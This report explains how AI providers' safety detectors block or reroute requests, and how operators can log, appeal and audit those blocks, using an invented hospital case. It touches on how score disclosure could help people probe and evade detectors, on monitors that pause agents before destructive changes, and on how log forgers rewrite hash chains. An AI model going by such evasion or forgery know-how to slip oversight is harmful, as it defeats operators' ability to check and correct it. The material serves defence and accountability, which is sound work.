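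The table compares what the providers document.

| | OpenAI's moderation service | Anthropic's refusal | OpenAI's cybersecurity check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides whether to intervene | Operator | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Form | Results in an ordinary response | Successful response with the stop reason "refusal" | Error, sometimes mid-stream |
| Reason given | Flags in 13 categories | One of five categories and an explanation, or neither | Error code |
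| Score | One per category | None | None |
| Threshold | None | None | None |
| Detector version | An alias in the example | None | None |

Anthropic's billing rules are indirect evidence of accuracy. If a refusal arrives before any output, Anthropic charges for it only in the categories "bio", "frontier_llm" and "reasoning_extraction", where it measured low volumes of false positives as of September 2026. This suggests false positives are more common in "cyber" and "general_harms". But a detector can produce few false positives and still be inaccurate. For example, if 60 of a category's 100 daily refusals are mistakes, the volume of false positives is low but most of the refusals are wrong.

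Operators who use Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft may have a different record from those who buy it from Anthropic. Anthropic can retry a declined request on a fallback model within a single API call, but only on its own API and on a Google Cloud service that it manages. Elsewhere, the operator's software has to retry the request. It can use Anthropic's ready-made component, which adds the same handover markers to responses, or the operator's own code, in which case the operator must also log the retries. Microsoft lets Azure OpenAI customers configure the safety settings, so operators there should also save their own configuration.

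### Logging traps in Anthropic's design

An operator can receive everything Anthropic sends and still have a misleading log. The table lists the main causes and the fields that reveal them.

| What happens | What a careless log suggests | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| A refusal arrives with HTTP status 200, or as "succeeded" in a batch | Nothing went wrong | `stop_reason` for every response and batch item |
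| The category and explanation are null | The block is missing from counts by category | `stop_details.type`, with null kept as a value of its own |
| Anthropic rewords an explanation | A new kind of block has appeared | `category` for counting; the exact text as a record of what the user saw |
| A later turn goes straight to the fallback model | The requested model answered | The requested model, `model`, `usage.iterations` and a conversation identifier |
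| The model changes partway through a streamed answer | The first model wrote all of it | `to.model` in the handover marker, and the final `usage.iterations` |
| The fallback model is too busy to take over | The refusal was unavoidable | `stop_details.recommended_model` |

Anthropic describes a null category as a normal, permanent value for refusals that match no named category. A logging job that treats null as missing data and discards those rows would delete records of real blocks. Software should identify refusals by their stop reason, then check the category.

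Later turns that go straight to the fallback model are harder to catch because they have no handover marker. Operators can identify them from `usage.iterations`, which lists the attempts behind each response. On an ordinary switch, the list has a "message" entry for the model that declined and a "fallback_message" entry for the one that took over. On these later turns, it has a "fallback_message" entry but no "message" entry.

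A "fallback_message" entry doesn't prove that the fallback model answered, because the last model in a chain gets one even if it also declines. Operators therefore need to log the stop reason as well. They also need a conversation identifier to trace why the model switched, because a turn that no model declined has no refusal category and the reason for the switch is several entries earlier. Anthropic may try the original model again at any time, so a single conversation could move back and forth between two models.

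When a detector stops a streamed answer partway and a fallback model finishes it, the start of the stream still names the requested model. Software that saves the model's name when the stream opens will attribute the whole answer to the requested model. If a hospital using such software later found a wrong dose in the second half, it would complain about the requested model even though the fallback model made the error.

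If the fallback model has reached its rate limit, Anthropic skips the attempt and returns the original refusal, with a model to try directly in the `recommended_model` field. The pharmacist could therefore get an answer at 9:00 and a block at 10:42 for the same request, even though no score or threshold had changed. Without `recommended_model`, the hospital would probably suspect the detector.

UK AISI's *Fallbacks* shows that careful logging is feasible. The UK government's AI Security Institute maintains Inspect, a program for testing AI models. For each answer affected by a switch to a fallback model, Inspect saves the requested model, the model that answered and the chain of handovers. It saves the same kind of entry, with an empty chain, for later turns that go straight to the fallback model, so a researcher can find them with one filter.

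By default, Inspect continues the test after a plain refusal and usually scores the refused task zero, so the refusal looks like a task the model couldn't do. UK AISI provides an option that raises an error instead. A hospital that measures how often its assistant answers correctly could likewise mistake a detector's block for a gap in the model's knowledge of pharmacology.

UK AISI states that once a fallback model has answered, the API doesn't report why the first model declined, but Anthropic describes a handover marker that includes the refusal category. Anthropic runs the API, so its page is more likely to be right, though either page could be out of date. Operators can check by saving and inspecting the raw responses to a few requests that a fallback model answered.

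### The Codex users who found another model in their logs

In February 2026, people using OpenAI's coding tool Codex discovered for themselves that their requests could be switched to an older model. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex on 5 February with automated detectors for suspicious cybersecurity activity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), published that day, warned that the safeguards might affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI was still calibrating them. It didn't mention the possible switch.

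A week later, a subscriber wrote in a Hacker News post, *Ask HN* (2026), that Codex had become much slower and felt different one afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logging and found an entry from 20:41 UTC on 12 February that listed the answering model as "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11", although the subscriber had been using GPT-5.3-Codex. The entry included no reason for the change. An anonymous post with one line of a log would be weak evidence on its own.

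However, OpenAI confirmed that it was sending high-risk traffic to GPT-5.2, which is less capable in cybersecurity. It expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic and acknowledged that the detectors might occasionally flag legitimate work or work unrelated to security. It did not publish a false-positive rate or say how many people it had rerouted. Its explanation fits the subscriber's log but doesn't establish what triggered the switch in that case.

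The checks also applied mostly to whole accounts. OpenAI told affected users that they could regain access to GPT-5.3-Codex by verifying their identity, and it planned to move to checks on individual requests in most cases. As with delayed answers, a request might have been rerouted because of earlier ones, so each rerouted request's log entry would have needed a pointer to the decision about the account.

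OpenAI then made the switch visible to users through a change to the Codex code, *Add per-turn notice when a request is downgraded to a fallback model*. Codex compares the model the server reports with the one the user requested. If they differ, it shows one warning per turn, which explains the reroute and directs the user to the verification page. It also detects a change of model partway through an answer.

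On 17 February, OpenAI added a separate notification called `model/rerouted`, which other software built on Codex can display or save, according to its *Commit graph* (2026). OpenAI intended it to also cover future reroutes for other reasons, such as a shortage of computing capacity. An operator who stores the notification therefore needs to store the reason with it. Otherwise, the hospital's statistics could count requests rerouted because of a capacity shortage as suspicious.

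Within hours, OpenAI changed the code behind the notices to make false warnings less likely. The code no longer compared one of the two places where the server gave the model's name. One plausible cause of false warnings is that a model can have both a short name and a dated one. A program that compares "gpt-5.2" with "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" letter by letter will report a switch that never happened. An operator who builds a similar check should first list which names refer to the same model.

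### Whether to disclose scores and thresholds

Naming the model that answered is now fairly uncontroversial, but people still disagree about disclosing the score that triggered the switch. The developer with the flagged image wanted to accept publishable pictures of weapons, skulls and revealing clothing while staying strict about threats and anything sexual involving minors. Someone in the same thread replied that OpenAI should return the threshold for each flag, because developers otherwise have to guess it. The request seems reasonable for this service, since OpenAI already publishes the scores and leaves the decision to the operator, so withholding the thresholds protects very little.

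Disclosure would also help an operator dispute a provider's block. Suppose the hospital's blocks double in the second week of September. If its log shows only "general_harms", the hospital can't tell whether its staff are asking different questions, the detector is new or the threshold has moved. If the log also included scores, and the extra blocks all scored between 0.80 and 0.85, the hospital could ask the provider to restore the old threshold for its pharmacists.

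The main argument against disclosing detector scores to operators is that people probing a safeguard can use the scores too, and can learn more from a precise score than from a plain refusal. Anthropic evidently regards probing as a real problem, since it charges for some refusals to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. The argument is strongest for detectors that protect against catastrophic misuse, such as help with biological weapons, where one successful attempt could outweigh the annoyance of thousands of customers. It is weaker for a hospital's questions about drug interactions, since a pharmacist could answer most of them from a reference book.

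Providers might also worry that operators will misread the scores. A score that looks like near-certainty, such as the pharmacist's 0.83, can mean a chance of half a percent, and a hospital that received the number without explanation might discipline an employee over it. That risk is a good reason to send the score with its threshold and the share of similar flags that proved correct. It doesn't justify sending nothing, because a bare refusal also sounds like an accusation.

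It is unclear how much disclosure would help operators or people trying to evade detectors. The providers' documents and the developers' posts contain no measurements of how many wrong blocks operators would overturn with the scores, or how much faster a determined person would get past a detector. Providers therefore have to judge the stakes when deciding how much to disclose, and could reasonably decide differently for each category, as Anthropic already does with billing.

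### Score bands, delays and vetted access

Instead of disclosing an exact score or no score, providers could report a band, such as "just above the threshold". A band gives an operator most of what it needs to spot a pattern, and gives someone probing the detector less information than an exact score would. The odds rise steeply as a score approaches 1, so a single band from 0.95 upwards would group together very different evidence. If the scores are calibrated, bands of 0.80 to 0.90, 0.90 to 0.99 and above 0.99 would separate the odds better, starting at 4 to 1, 9 to 1 and 99 to 1.

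The pharmacist's question would fall in the lowest of these bands, so the operator would know that it was a borderline case but not whether raising the threshold to 0.85 would let it through, since the band also contains scores of 0.89. A provider willing to adjust thresholds for some customers would need to put a band boundary at each threshold it offers.

A provider could instead send exact scores after a delay. Anyone probing the detector would then have to wait for feedback. With a 30-day delay, the hospital would receive the 0.83 score on 14 October, far too late to help the patient but in time for a quarterly safety review. The first scores judged against the threshold lowered on 5 September would not arrive until 5 October, which is a long time for a ward to work under a bad setting. The provider should therefore announce threshold changes immediately, even if it delays the scores.

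Vetted access looks more promising for a hospital, which is easy to identify and has a lot to lose from misuse. OpenAI already vets customers for its cybersecurity models. It says one level of approval covers only a specific person or service, project, model and product, and a more powerful level requires separate approval. This programme covers access to models, not detector scores, but a provider could use a similar approval process to let the hospital's medication safety lead see scores for the hospital's own traffic. If the scores leaked, the provider would know whose access to withdraw.

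Vetting would leave some people out. OpenAI concedes that its programme may not suit everyone, and a small charity running a drug-advice line would probably find it harder to apply than a hospital group would. Approval also shouldn't depend on how much a customer spends, because customers with little influence over a provider would then have the least evidence of its mistakes.

For those operators, an independent auditor could examine the scores and thresholds at the provider. The auditor could draw a random sample of blocks from each kind of customer, have people with relevant expertise judge them, and publish the share that were wrong. A finding such as "Of 400 blocked questions from clinical users, 380 broke no rule" would help the charity a great deal without revealing any scores. The auditor would need access to the blocked text and some evidence of who had asked.

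## How a blocked request is contested and the error corrected

In the invented case, the system blocked the pharmacist's question at 10:42 and the hospital's medication safety lead reversed the block at 11:26. A patient may not be able to wait 44 minutes, so the pharmacist should meanwhile check the doses in a reference book or with a colleague. The appeal is still worth making because it can uncover a bad setting that affects every pharmacist in the hospital.

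### The pharmacist's appeal

The reviewer first retrieves the record. The hospital copied the request identifier, 7F3A, into its own log, so it can ask the provider for the matching entry. Together the two entries contain the question, the user's role, the score, the threshold and the detector's version. If either organisation deletes old entries automatically, it has to exempt these until the appeal is over.

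The provider then reruns version 4.2 of the detector on the exact original input, which may include earlier turns of the conversation as well as the question. If the score is 0.83 again, a temporary fault on the day is unlikely. A score of 0.829 would make no difference here, although such a small change would matter for a request that originally scored exactly 0.80. If the score is 0.61, either something went wrong in September or the provider has rerun the wrong text.

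Next, the provider compares the score with the threshold in force on 14 September. The score of 0.83 was above the threshold of 0.80, and change record C-118 shows who approved that threshold. The system therefore worked as configured, but the appeal must still determine whether the request should have been blocked.

The medication safety lead has to judge the question itself against the rule in force that day, preferably before seeing the results of the technical checks: "Do not give dose information that would help someone poison a person." The lead also needs to know who asked. OpenAI acknowledges, in describing how it reviews possible threats of violence, that automated systems may pick up signs of concern without fully capturing intent or nuance. Here, a pharmacist on duty was checking two current prescriptions, so the lead reverses the block. If the lead were unsure, a second person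 could decide.

Once the block is reversed, the provider lets the pharmacist's question through to the model, which may still decline it, because its trained refusals are separate from the detector. The provider should also remove the block from any running count of suspicious requests. Otherwise a mistake that the hospital has already corrected could contribute to a later suspension. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic documents a way for an operator to release a blocked answer like this one, so the example assumes a special agreement between the hospital and its provider.

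Finally, the reviewer logs the reversal as a new entry linked to INT-20931 and leaves the original entry unchanged. Replacing "blocked" with "allowed" would remove the mistake from the statistics that operators could use to prevent similar ones.

### A wrong score, a wrong threshold or a wrong rule

The pharmacist knows only that the assistant didn't answer. The people with access to the log have to work out what went wrong, because each kind of error needs a different fix.

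| Ground of challenge | Evidence for it | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| The score was wrong | The same detector version gives the same input a different score, or a harmless change of wording moves the score sharply | Fix the fault or retrain the detector |
| The threshold was wrong | Reviewers reverse nearly all the blocks just above it | Raise it for everyone or for this customer |
| The rule doesn't cover the case | The written rule permits the answer once the reviewer knows who asked and why | Clarify the rule and give the system the missing information |

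The rerun gave 0.83, so there is no sign of a malfunction. The hospital has a better case against the threshold. Its reviewers upheld only 1 of 60 blocks with scores from 0.80 to 0.85, so the lower threshold stopped 59 harmless requests to catch one violation. Keeping that threshold is reasonable only if missing one violation would be at least as bad as wrongly blocking 59 requests. Sixty cases are too few to decide this, so the provider should add reviews from other hospitals.

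The pharmacist's appeal is strongest when it challenges the rule. Even with the threshold back at 0.85, the system would still have blocked a colleague's equally legitimate question that scored 0.87. An exception for identified clinical staff would cover both pharmacists, provided the hospital's software identifies the user to the system.

Reversing a block corrects that one decision, but a single reversal seldom justifies a new threshold. It can justify a clearer rule, because one case may be enough to show that the rule was written without considering users such as pharmacists.

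### Complaining to OpenAI

OpenAI's published procedures are better suited to repeated errors than to a single block. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users to press the thumbs-down button, where available, if they think a block is a mistake. OpenAI uses this feedback to improve its systems but doesn't promise an answer. If it repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, the user can contact OpenAI Support with these details:

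- the exact safety message
- the model, and whether the request went through ChatGPT, Codex or the API
- when the block happened, including the time zone
- the request ID, if there is one
- a short account of the task with sensitive details removed
- the organisation's name or ID

A hospital with a good log can supply nearly all of this in a few minutes. The description takes more care because it has to show that the request was legitimate without revealing anything about the patient. "A ward pharmacist was checking whether two prescribed drugs are safe together" would probably be enough.

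OpenAI also suggests trying again with a narrower request, but warns that new wording doesn't change whether a request is allowed. The hospital should link any retries to the original block.

Suspensions involve two different seven-day periods. When OpenAI limits access because of suspicious cybersecurity activity, it tells customers to contact support if they need access restored "before the 7-day period ends". The limit therefore seems to last a week, and an appeal can shorten it. But under the checks OpenAI introduced with GPT-5, an organisation usually has seven days to stop making high-risk requests after it receives an error and a warning email. If the requests continue beyond that, the organisation loses access to the model. A manager who confuses the two periods could spend the week waiting for access to return when the hospital was supposed to stop the requests.

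An individual user can be worse off, because OpenAI says it "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". It blocks the code that identifies a user after a violation it considers highly certain. It currently applies these blocks to suspicious biology or chemical activity, which a pharmacist's work can resemble. If OpenAI wrongly blocked user 5518, even a successful appeal wouldn't restore that identifier. The hospital could create a new one, but OpenAI tells operators to prevent blocked users from opening new accounts, so it would be wise to get OpenAI's agreement first.

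OpenAI includes an appeal link in its notification emails for account-wide warnings and suspensions. If a customer receives separate notices about a suspension and another action, each link applies only to the decision in that notice. The hospital should therefore direct these emails to a shared inbox and keep them with the log. OpenAI asks for the user ID, the organisation ID and the reasons the decision was wrong. It doesn't guarantee that a review will restore a closed account.

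A review can also end without explaining the decision to the user. In *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user of the company's coding tool describes appealing against a warning. The user says the reply didn't identify the prompt that caused the warning or the relevant policy, or explain what to avoid in future. This is one person's unverified account, but a user who receives such a reply doesn't know how to prevent another warning.

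OpenAI says that support staff for its cybersecurity customer vetting programme can't override a failed identity check or explain the checks behind it. It admits that a fault in its verification process led it to remove access from some individual accounts. It apologised, but the people affected had to apply again, with no guarantee of getting their access back.

Users have much more control over one newer kind of intervention. A monitoring system can pause an agent that uses OpenAI's Astra models if the agent may have misunderstood its instructions, for instance before it makes a destructive change. OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?* explains that users can read the findings and, in some cases, let the agent continue. This makes sense because users know what they asked for. It wouldn't work for questions about poisoning, since a poisoner would approve the request.

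A privacy setting can weaken an appeal under the same monitoring system. If a customer has arranged for OpenAI to retain none of its data, OpenAI can't explain in detail what the system detected, and the user can't resume the conversation. A hospital might choose this setting to protect patients, but it would then have to rely on its own log to contest a block.

### Complaining to Anthropic

Anthropic tells developers to contact support with the request ID only when the model still declines a reworded request in the "reasoning_extraction" category. It acknowledges that harmless work can trigger the other four categories, but for those it mainly recommends retrying on another model. In *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API safety filters*, which covers an older model, Anthropic invites customers to contact API support about any request they believe was wrongly blocked. The hospital could reasonably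 do the same for a "general_harms" refusal and include the request ID.

A retry on another model may get the pharmacist an answer faster than an appeal, but it doesn't correct the detector that blocked the request. The pharmacist is also less likely to complain after a retry, so a provider that counts complaints may underestimate its errors. Anthropic recommends counting refusals and answers from fallback models separately and setting an alert on the gap between them. The gap is roughly the number of refusals that left someone without an answer, and those cases are a sensible place to start a review.

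Anthropic has clearer procedures for accounts. According to Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeal*, a banned user logs in and fills in an appeal form, and a member of an organisation on hold clicks "Request a review". Users can dispute a warning by email. Anthropic warns on the page that replies are taking longer than usual.

The delay matters most when a whole company loses access. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* reports that a company with more than 60 accounts lost access in April 2026 and complained publicly that its only means of appeal was a Google form. Anthropic later restored the service, though a company with fewer followers might have waited longer. The only apparent explanation was that the ban had been a false positive. The article suggests that an automated system was probably responsible, but that is an inference.

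### Rights under EU law

EU law gives some people stronger rights than a support form does, but these rights probably don't cover a chatbot's refusal to answer one question.

Article 17 of the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) applies to hosting services, which store information that users provide. A host that removes content or suspends an account because it considers the content illegal or against its terms generally has to send the affected person or organisation a statement of reasons. This must include the facts behind the decision, the law or term the host relied on, any use of automated tools, and the ways to challenge the decision. The forum user who couldn't identify the problem prompt would have learned much more from such a statement.

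Article 20 requires an internal complaints system only for online platforms, the hosts that spread users' content to the public, and generally exempts small companies. In the text published by the law firm Hannes Snellman, users have at least six months to complain from the day they learn of the decision. Platforms must handle complaints in a "timely, non-discriminatory, diligent and non-arbitrary manner". They must reverse unfounded decisions and can't leave complaints entirely to automated tools.

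The pharmacist probably can't use either article, because the hospital's assistant declined to write an answer that only she would have seen and didn't remove anything she had stored or published. She would have a better argument under Article 17 if the provider suspended an account containing her saved conversations, though a court might first have to decide whether the assistant is a hosting service. Both articles would fit better if the provider took down a conversation she had shared publicly.

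Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects individuals, so the pharmacist could invoke it but the hospital couldn't. In principle, it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects on a person or affect them "similarly significantly". It exempts decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. Even then, the person must have safeguards. For contracts and consent, these include at least the right to have a human intervene, to give their own view and to contest the decision.

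The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's highest court, the CJEU, and usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA gave the woman her score and broadly described its method, but refused to reveal the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy. It also argued that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

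The court disagreed, ruling that when a bank "draws strongly" on a score, calculating the score is itself an automated decision. In this case, a low score had led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The court was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't have the information.

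A provider and a hospital could create the same gap if the provider scored employees' requests for signs of misuse and the hospital suspended nearly everyone with a high score. Under SCHUFA, the score itself could be a decision about the employee, even if a manager at the hospital signed each suspension. The pharmacist's single block is a much weaker case. It was automatic, but the detector assessed her words rather than her character or reliability, and she could find the answer elsewhere. A court would probably not consider the effect on her significant enough.

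If Article 22 does apply, the person can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the decision. The CJEU explained this phrase in a case about the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. According to the judgment, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her indicated very good credit, although the assessment had treated her as unable to pay. An expert in the Austrian proceedings recommended disclosing her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value.

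*Automated credit assessment* (2025), the CJEU's press release on its judgment, explains that handing over an algorithm is not enough, because an algorithm isn't a concise and intelligible explanation. The company has to describe the procedure it actually used so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. One suitable way to do this is to explain how far different personal data would have changed the result.

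A formula with a thousand learned weights would be useless to the pharmacist. A better explanation would be "The system used only the words of your question and did not take your job into account," which is short and gives her the basis for her appeal.

A company that claims a trade secret must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also ruled out national laws that deny access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake. A provider might withhold a threshold for another reason, such as making the detector harder to evade. The ruling dealt with trade secrets and other people's data, so it doesn't settle that argument, but private disclosure to an authority would be a sensible solution there too.

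Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an operator uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. An annex to the Act lists most of these uses, including hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. The right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. If a hospital used a triage system to rank patients, a patient could therefore ask for an explanation, but Article 86 doesn't provide a right to have the ranking changed.

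The ward assistant answers questions about drugs, so it probably isn't on the list. The block also came from the provider's detector, whereas Article 86 concerns decisions by the operator. For an ordinary refusal, the hospital's contract may be more useful than any of these laws. It could give the hospital a named contact at the provider, a deadline for reviews and access to the score.

### Estimating error rates from the log

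OpenAI and Anthropic don't state on their appeal pages how many appeals succeed. Such a figure would be easy to misread, because people who appeal are not a random sample of those the system blocked.

The share of appealed blocks that reviewers reverse can be a misleading measure of how often a detector is wrong. In the earlier example of a large public assistant, the detector flags 5,895 of 1,000,000 daily requests, and 4,995 of those flags, or 84.7 percent, are wrong. If 2 percent of the wrongly blocked users and 1 percent of the users who broke the rule appeal, reviewers who judge every case correctly will reverse about 100 of 109 blocks, or 92 percent. If 1 percent of the wrongly blocked users and 10 percent of the rule-breakers appeal, the same reviewers will reverse about 50 of 140, or 36 percent, even though the detector is wrong just as often.

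A provider could also divide the 100 reversals by all 5,895 blocks and report that it had to correct only 1.7 percent of them. The arithmetic would be right, but it would treat every block that nobody contested as correct.

A random sample of flags avoids this problem. If reviewers examine 400 random flags and find 61 real violations, the estimated precision is about 15 percent, with a margin of error that runs from roughly 12 to 19 percent. The sample also gives a good estimate of the false-positive rate, the share of harmless requests that the detector flags. Between 81 and 88 percent of the 5,895 flags, or about 4,800 to 5,200, were wrong. Almost all of the million requests were harmless, so the false-positive rate is close to 0.5 percent at either end of the range.

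Misses are much harder to count. The system let 994,105 requests through, and 100 of them broke the rule. If reviewers check 10,000 of these at random, they will find about one miss on average, and more than a third of the time they will find none. If they find none, they can conclude only that there were probably fewer than about 300 misses, so they can't tell whether the detector is catching every violation or only three quarters of them.

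It is more efficient to check a larger share of the requests that scored just below the threshold, where misses are likely to be more common. The provider divides the requests into score bands and estimates the total number of misses, $\hat{M}$, as

$$\hat{M} = \sum_b N_b \frac{m_b}{n_b}$$

Here $N_b$ is the number of requests in band $b$, $n_b$ is the number that reviewers checked, and $m_b$ is the number of misses they found. Multiplying by $N_b/n_b$ corrects for reviewers having checked a larger share of some bands than of others. The table shows an invented result for the same 10,000 checks.

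| Score | Requests let through | Actual misses, unknown to the provider | Checked | Misses found | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 to just under 0.80 | 4,105 | 70 | 2,000 | 34 | 69.8 |
| 0.10 to just under 0.50 | 90,000 | 25 | 4,000 | 1 | 22.5 |
| Below 0.10 | 900,000 | 5 | 4,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 994,105 | 100 | 10,000 | 35 | 92.3 |

Reviewers now find 35 misses instead of one, and the estimate of 92 is close to the true 100. Without the correction, they would have calculated 35 misses per 10,000 requests, or about 3,500 in total. Chance would still typically put the estimate off by about 42, compared with about 100 for a simple random sample. A single miss among the lowest scores would add 225 to the estimate.

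The provider should keep sampling the lowest band, even though checks there find little, and should also test the detector on known violations. When people find wording that gets past a detector, their requests may score very low, so a serious weakness could be hidden in that band. A hospital has far too little traffic to count the violations the detector misses, but it can measure how many of its blocks were wrong.

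Reviewers' mistakes can greatly inflate the estimate of missed violations. Suppose reviewers wrongly label only one harmless request in 1,000 as a violation. In a simple random sample of 10,000 requests, they would report about ten false misses for every real one, and the provider would estimate that it had missed more than 1,000 violations. A second reviewer should therefore check every apparent miss without knowing the first reviewer's decision. With only a few dozen cases to check, this adds little work to the original 10,000 reviews.

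## Keeping the log complete, unaltered and safe to hold

The pharmacist's appeal depended on a record that the provider had mostly written. If someone at the provider had changed the score from 0.83 to 0.93 after the hospital complained, the block would have looked better justified, and the hospital couldn't have detected the change from the record alone. The hospital also needs some way to notice a missing entry, and the pharmacist needs to know that strangers can't read her question.

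### How a hash chain exposes a change

A hash, the short fingerprint of a text, changes completely if one character of the text changes. With a good hash function, nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a fingerprint. In a hash chain, each entry's fingerprint also depends on the one before it:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, \text{record}_i)$$

Here $H$ is the hash function, $\text{record}_i$ is the text of entry $i$, and $h_i$ is its fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the software uses a fixed starting value. In the Python library by Ojewale and colleagues, this is the word "GENESIS".

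Suppose a log has three entries and someone changes the score in the second. The fingerprints in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Record | Stored fingerprint | Recomputed after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Threshold lowered from 0.85 to 0.80 | 4c1e | 4c1e |
| 2 | Question blocked at 0.83, altered to 0.93 | 9a07 | e35b |
| 3 | Block reversed by the hospital's reviewer | 71d2 | 08fc |

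Anyone who recomputes the chain finds that entries 2 and 3 no longer match their stored fingerprints. Entry 3's text is unchanged, but its fingerprint depends on entry 2's. If the forger updates only entry 2's fingerprint, from 9a07 to e35b, entry 3 still won't match.

But a forger who can write to the whole log can replace both fingerprints, and the chain will look intact. Doing so takes very little computing time, even for a long log. A chain that only the provider holds is therefore weak evidence in a dispute with the provider. If the hospital had written down 71d2 on the day of the appeal, it could show that the log had changed since.

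A chain protects the end of a log least. In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested a log for AI agents by editing or deleting entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000 entries. The chain alone detected the tampering at nine positions but not at the last entry, because no later entry contained that entry's fingerprint. Cutting off the end of a log can also leave a valid chain. *PerceptFence* (2026), which describes a safety filter for assistants that view a user's screen, acknowledges that its verification accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

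### Checkpoints held by someone else

The provider can solve both problems by regularly sending a signed checkpoint to an outside party. The checkpoint contains the time, the number of entries and the latest fingerprint. The provider signs it with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. If the provider later alters or removes an entry that the checkpoint covers, the log will no longer match the checkpoint.

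The checker has to get the public key from a trustworthy source. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) does not trust a key stored beside the signature, because a forger could supply both.

Checkpoints can also reveal whether a provider keeps two versions of its log, perhaps one for the hospital and another for a regulator. Each version can have a valid chain, so neither recipient would notice the problem on its own. In tests by Bindschaedler and colleagues, the verifier detected none of the ten split logs without an outside checkpoint and all ten with one. To detect a split, the hospital and the regulator would have to compare their checkpoints or get them from the same place.

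Bindschaedler and colleagues use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. They estimate that 100,000 entries, with a checkpoint every 100, would cost $6,885 on Ethereum itself and $2.30 on a cheaper network built on top of it. They acknowledge that simpler arrangements may be better when both sides have already agreed on an auditor. A hospital and its provider can use their contract to name an auditor who will hold the checkpoints.

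A forger can still alter entries written since the last checkpoint without detection. At one entry per second and 100 entries per checkpoint, the forger has up to 100 seconds to do so. If a provider sends only one checkpoint a month, the forger has up to a month, so a complaint could arrive while the relevant entries can still be changed.

### Proving that one entry is in the log

The hospital may want proof that a checkpoint covers the pharmacist's entry, but the provider can't show it other customers' records. A hash tree lets the provider prove this without revealing those records. The software hashes every entry, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. The provider puts this final hash, called the root, in the signed checkpoint.

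To prove that the pharmacist's entry is present, the provider sends the neighbouring hash at each level of the tree. The hospital combines the first with the hash of its own entry, combines the result with the second, and continues to the top. If the final hash equals the signed root, the entry was in the log when the provider signed the checkpoint. Each level halves the number of hashes, and $2^{20}$ is slightly more than a million, so the proof for one of a million entries takes about 20 hashes, or about 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Beshane found that verifying such a proof for a batch of 100,000 records took about 4 microseconds.

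These methods long predate AI logging. In 1997 Bellare and Yee described forward integrity, which means that someone who breaks into a machine can't secretly alter the entries it wrote before the break-in. Schneier and Kelsey developed secure logs for computer forensics in the late 1990s, and in 2009 Crosby and Wallach showed how tree-based logs could give short proofs. Schneier and Kelsey also recognised that once an attacker fully controls the machine, nobody can trust the new entries it writes, and this limit still applies.

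### Entries that are missing or were always false

If the provider's software had recorded the score as 0.93 in the first place, every fingerprint, signature and proof would still be valid. The chain would also be unbroken if the software had recorded nothing. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness isn't a goal of their system, which protects only the events that reach it. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) criticizes ordinary developer logs for the same gap, since each piece of code controls whether an entry is written.

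Rerunning the old detector, as in the pharmacist's appeal, is one way to check for a false score, provided that detector still exists. The simplest check for missing entries is to number every request. Beshane's prototype accepts a log after a restart only if its numbers run from zero to the end without a gap. But a request that bypasses the numbering software leaves no gap, so the gateway, where all requests enter, should assign the numbers.

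The provider can also compare counts. Suppose that in one day the gateway counts 12,000 requests, the detector reports 11,997 results (including failed checks), and the log has 11,990 entries. Three requests seem to have bypassed the detector, and seven results are missing from the log. Equal totals can hide a missing entry if another entry appears twice, so the provider should also match request identifiers. The hospital's own count of refusals is a useful check because the provider doesn't control it.

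A signed receipt gives the hospital evidence about a single request. Beshane's prototype returns one with each decision, tied to the request, the log entry and the entry's sequence number. If the provider later couldn't produce an entry matching the pharmacist's receipt, the hospital could prove that the entry was missing.

### Writing the entry before acting

A system that answers first and writes its log afterwards loses the entry if it crashes in between. Beshane measured how much waiting until the entry is safely on disk slows a system. With four threads sending requests at once, the median delay was 0.14 milliseconds when the software signed a receipt without waiting for the disk, and 16 milliseconds when it waited. Waiting also cut the number of requests it could handle from about 27,000 to 242 per second.

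A user waiting several seconds for an answer wouldn't notice 16 milliseconds. The lower capacity matters more, though 242 requests per second is still about 21 million a day, far more than the one million in the earlier example of a large public assistant. A bigger service would need several logs running in parallel, and someone would have to check each one for gaps. The prototype ran on one computer and checked requests against a single simple rule, so a real service might have different limits. An earlier paper on the system claimed speeds that its released code didn't reproduce, so Beshane rebuilt the system and published the raw measurements.

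Beshane's system stops if it can't write a log entry, because skipping an entry number would leave a gap in the log. On a hospital ward, a full disk would therefore take the assistant offline. A second log on another machine would reduce that risk.

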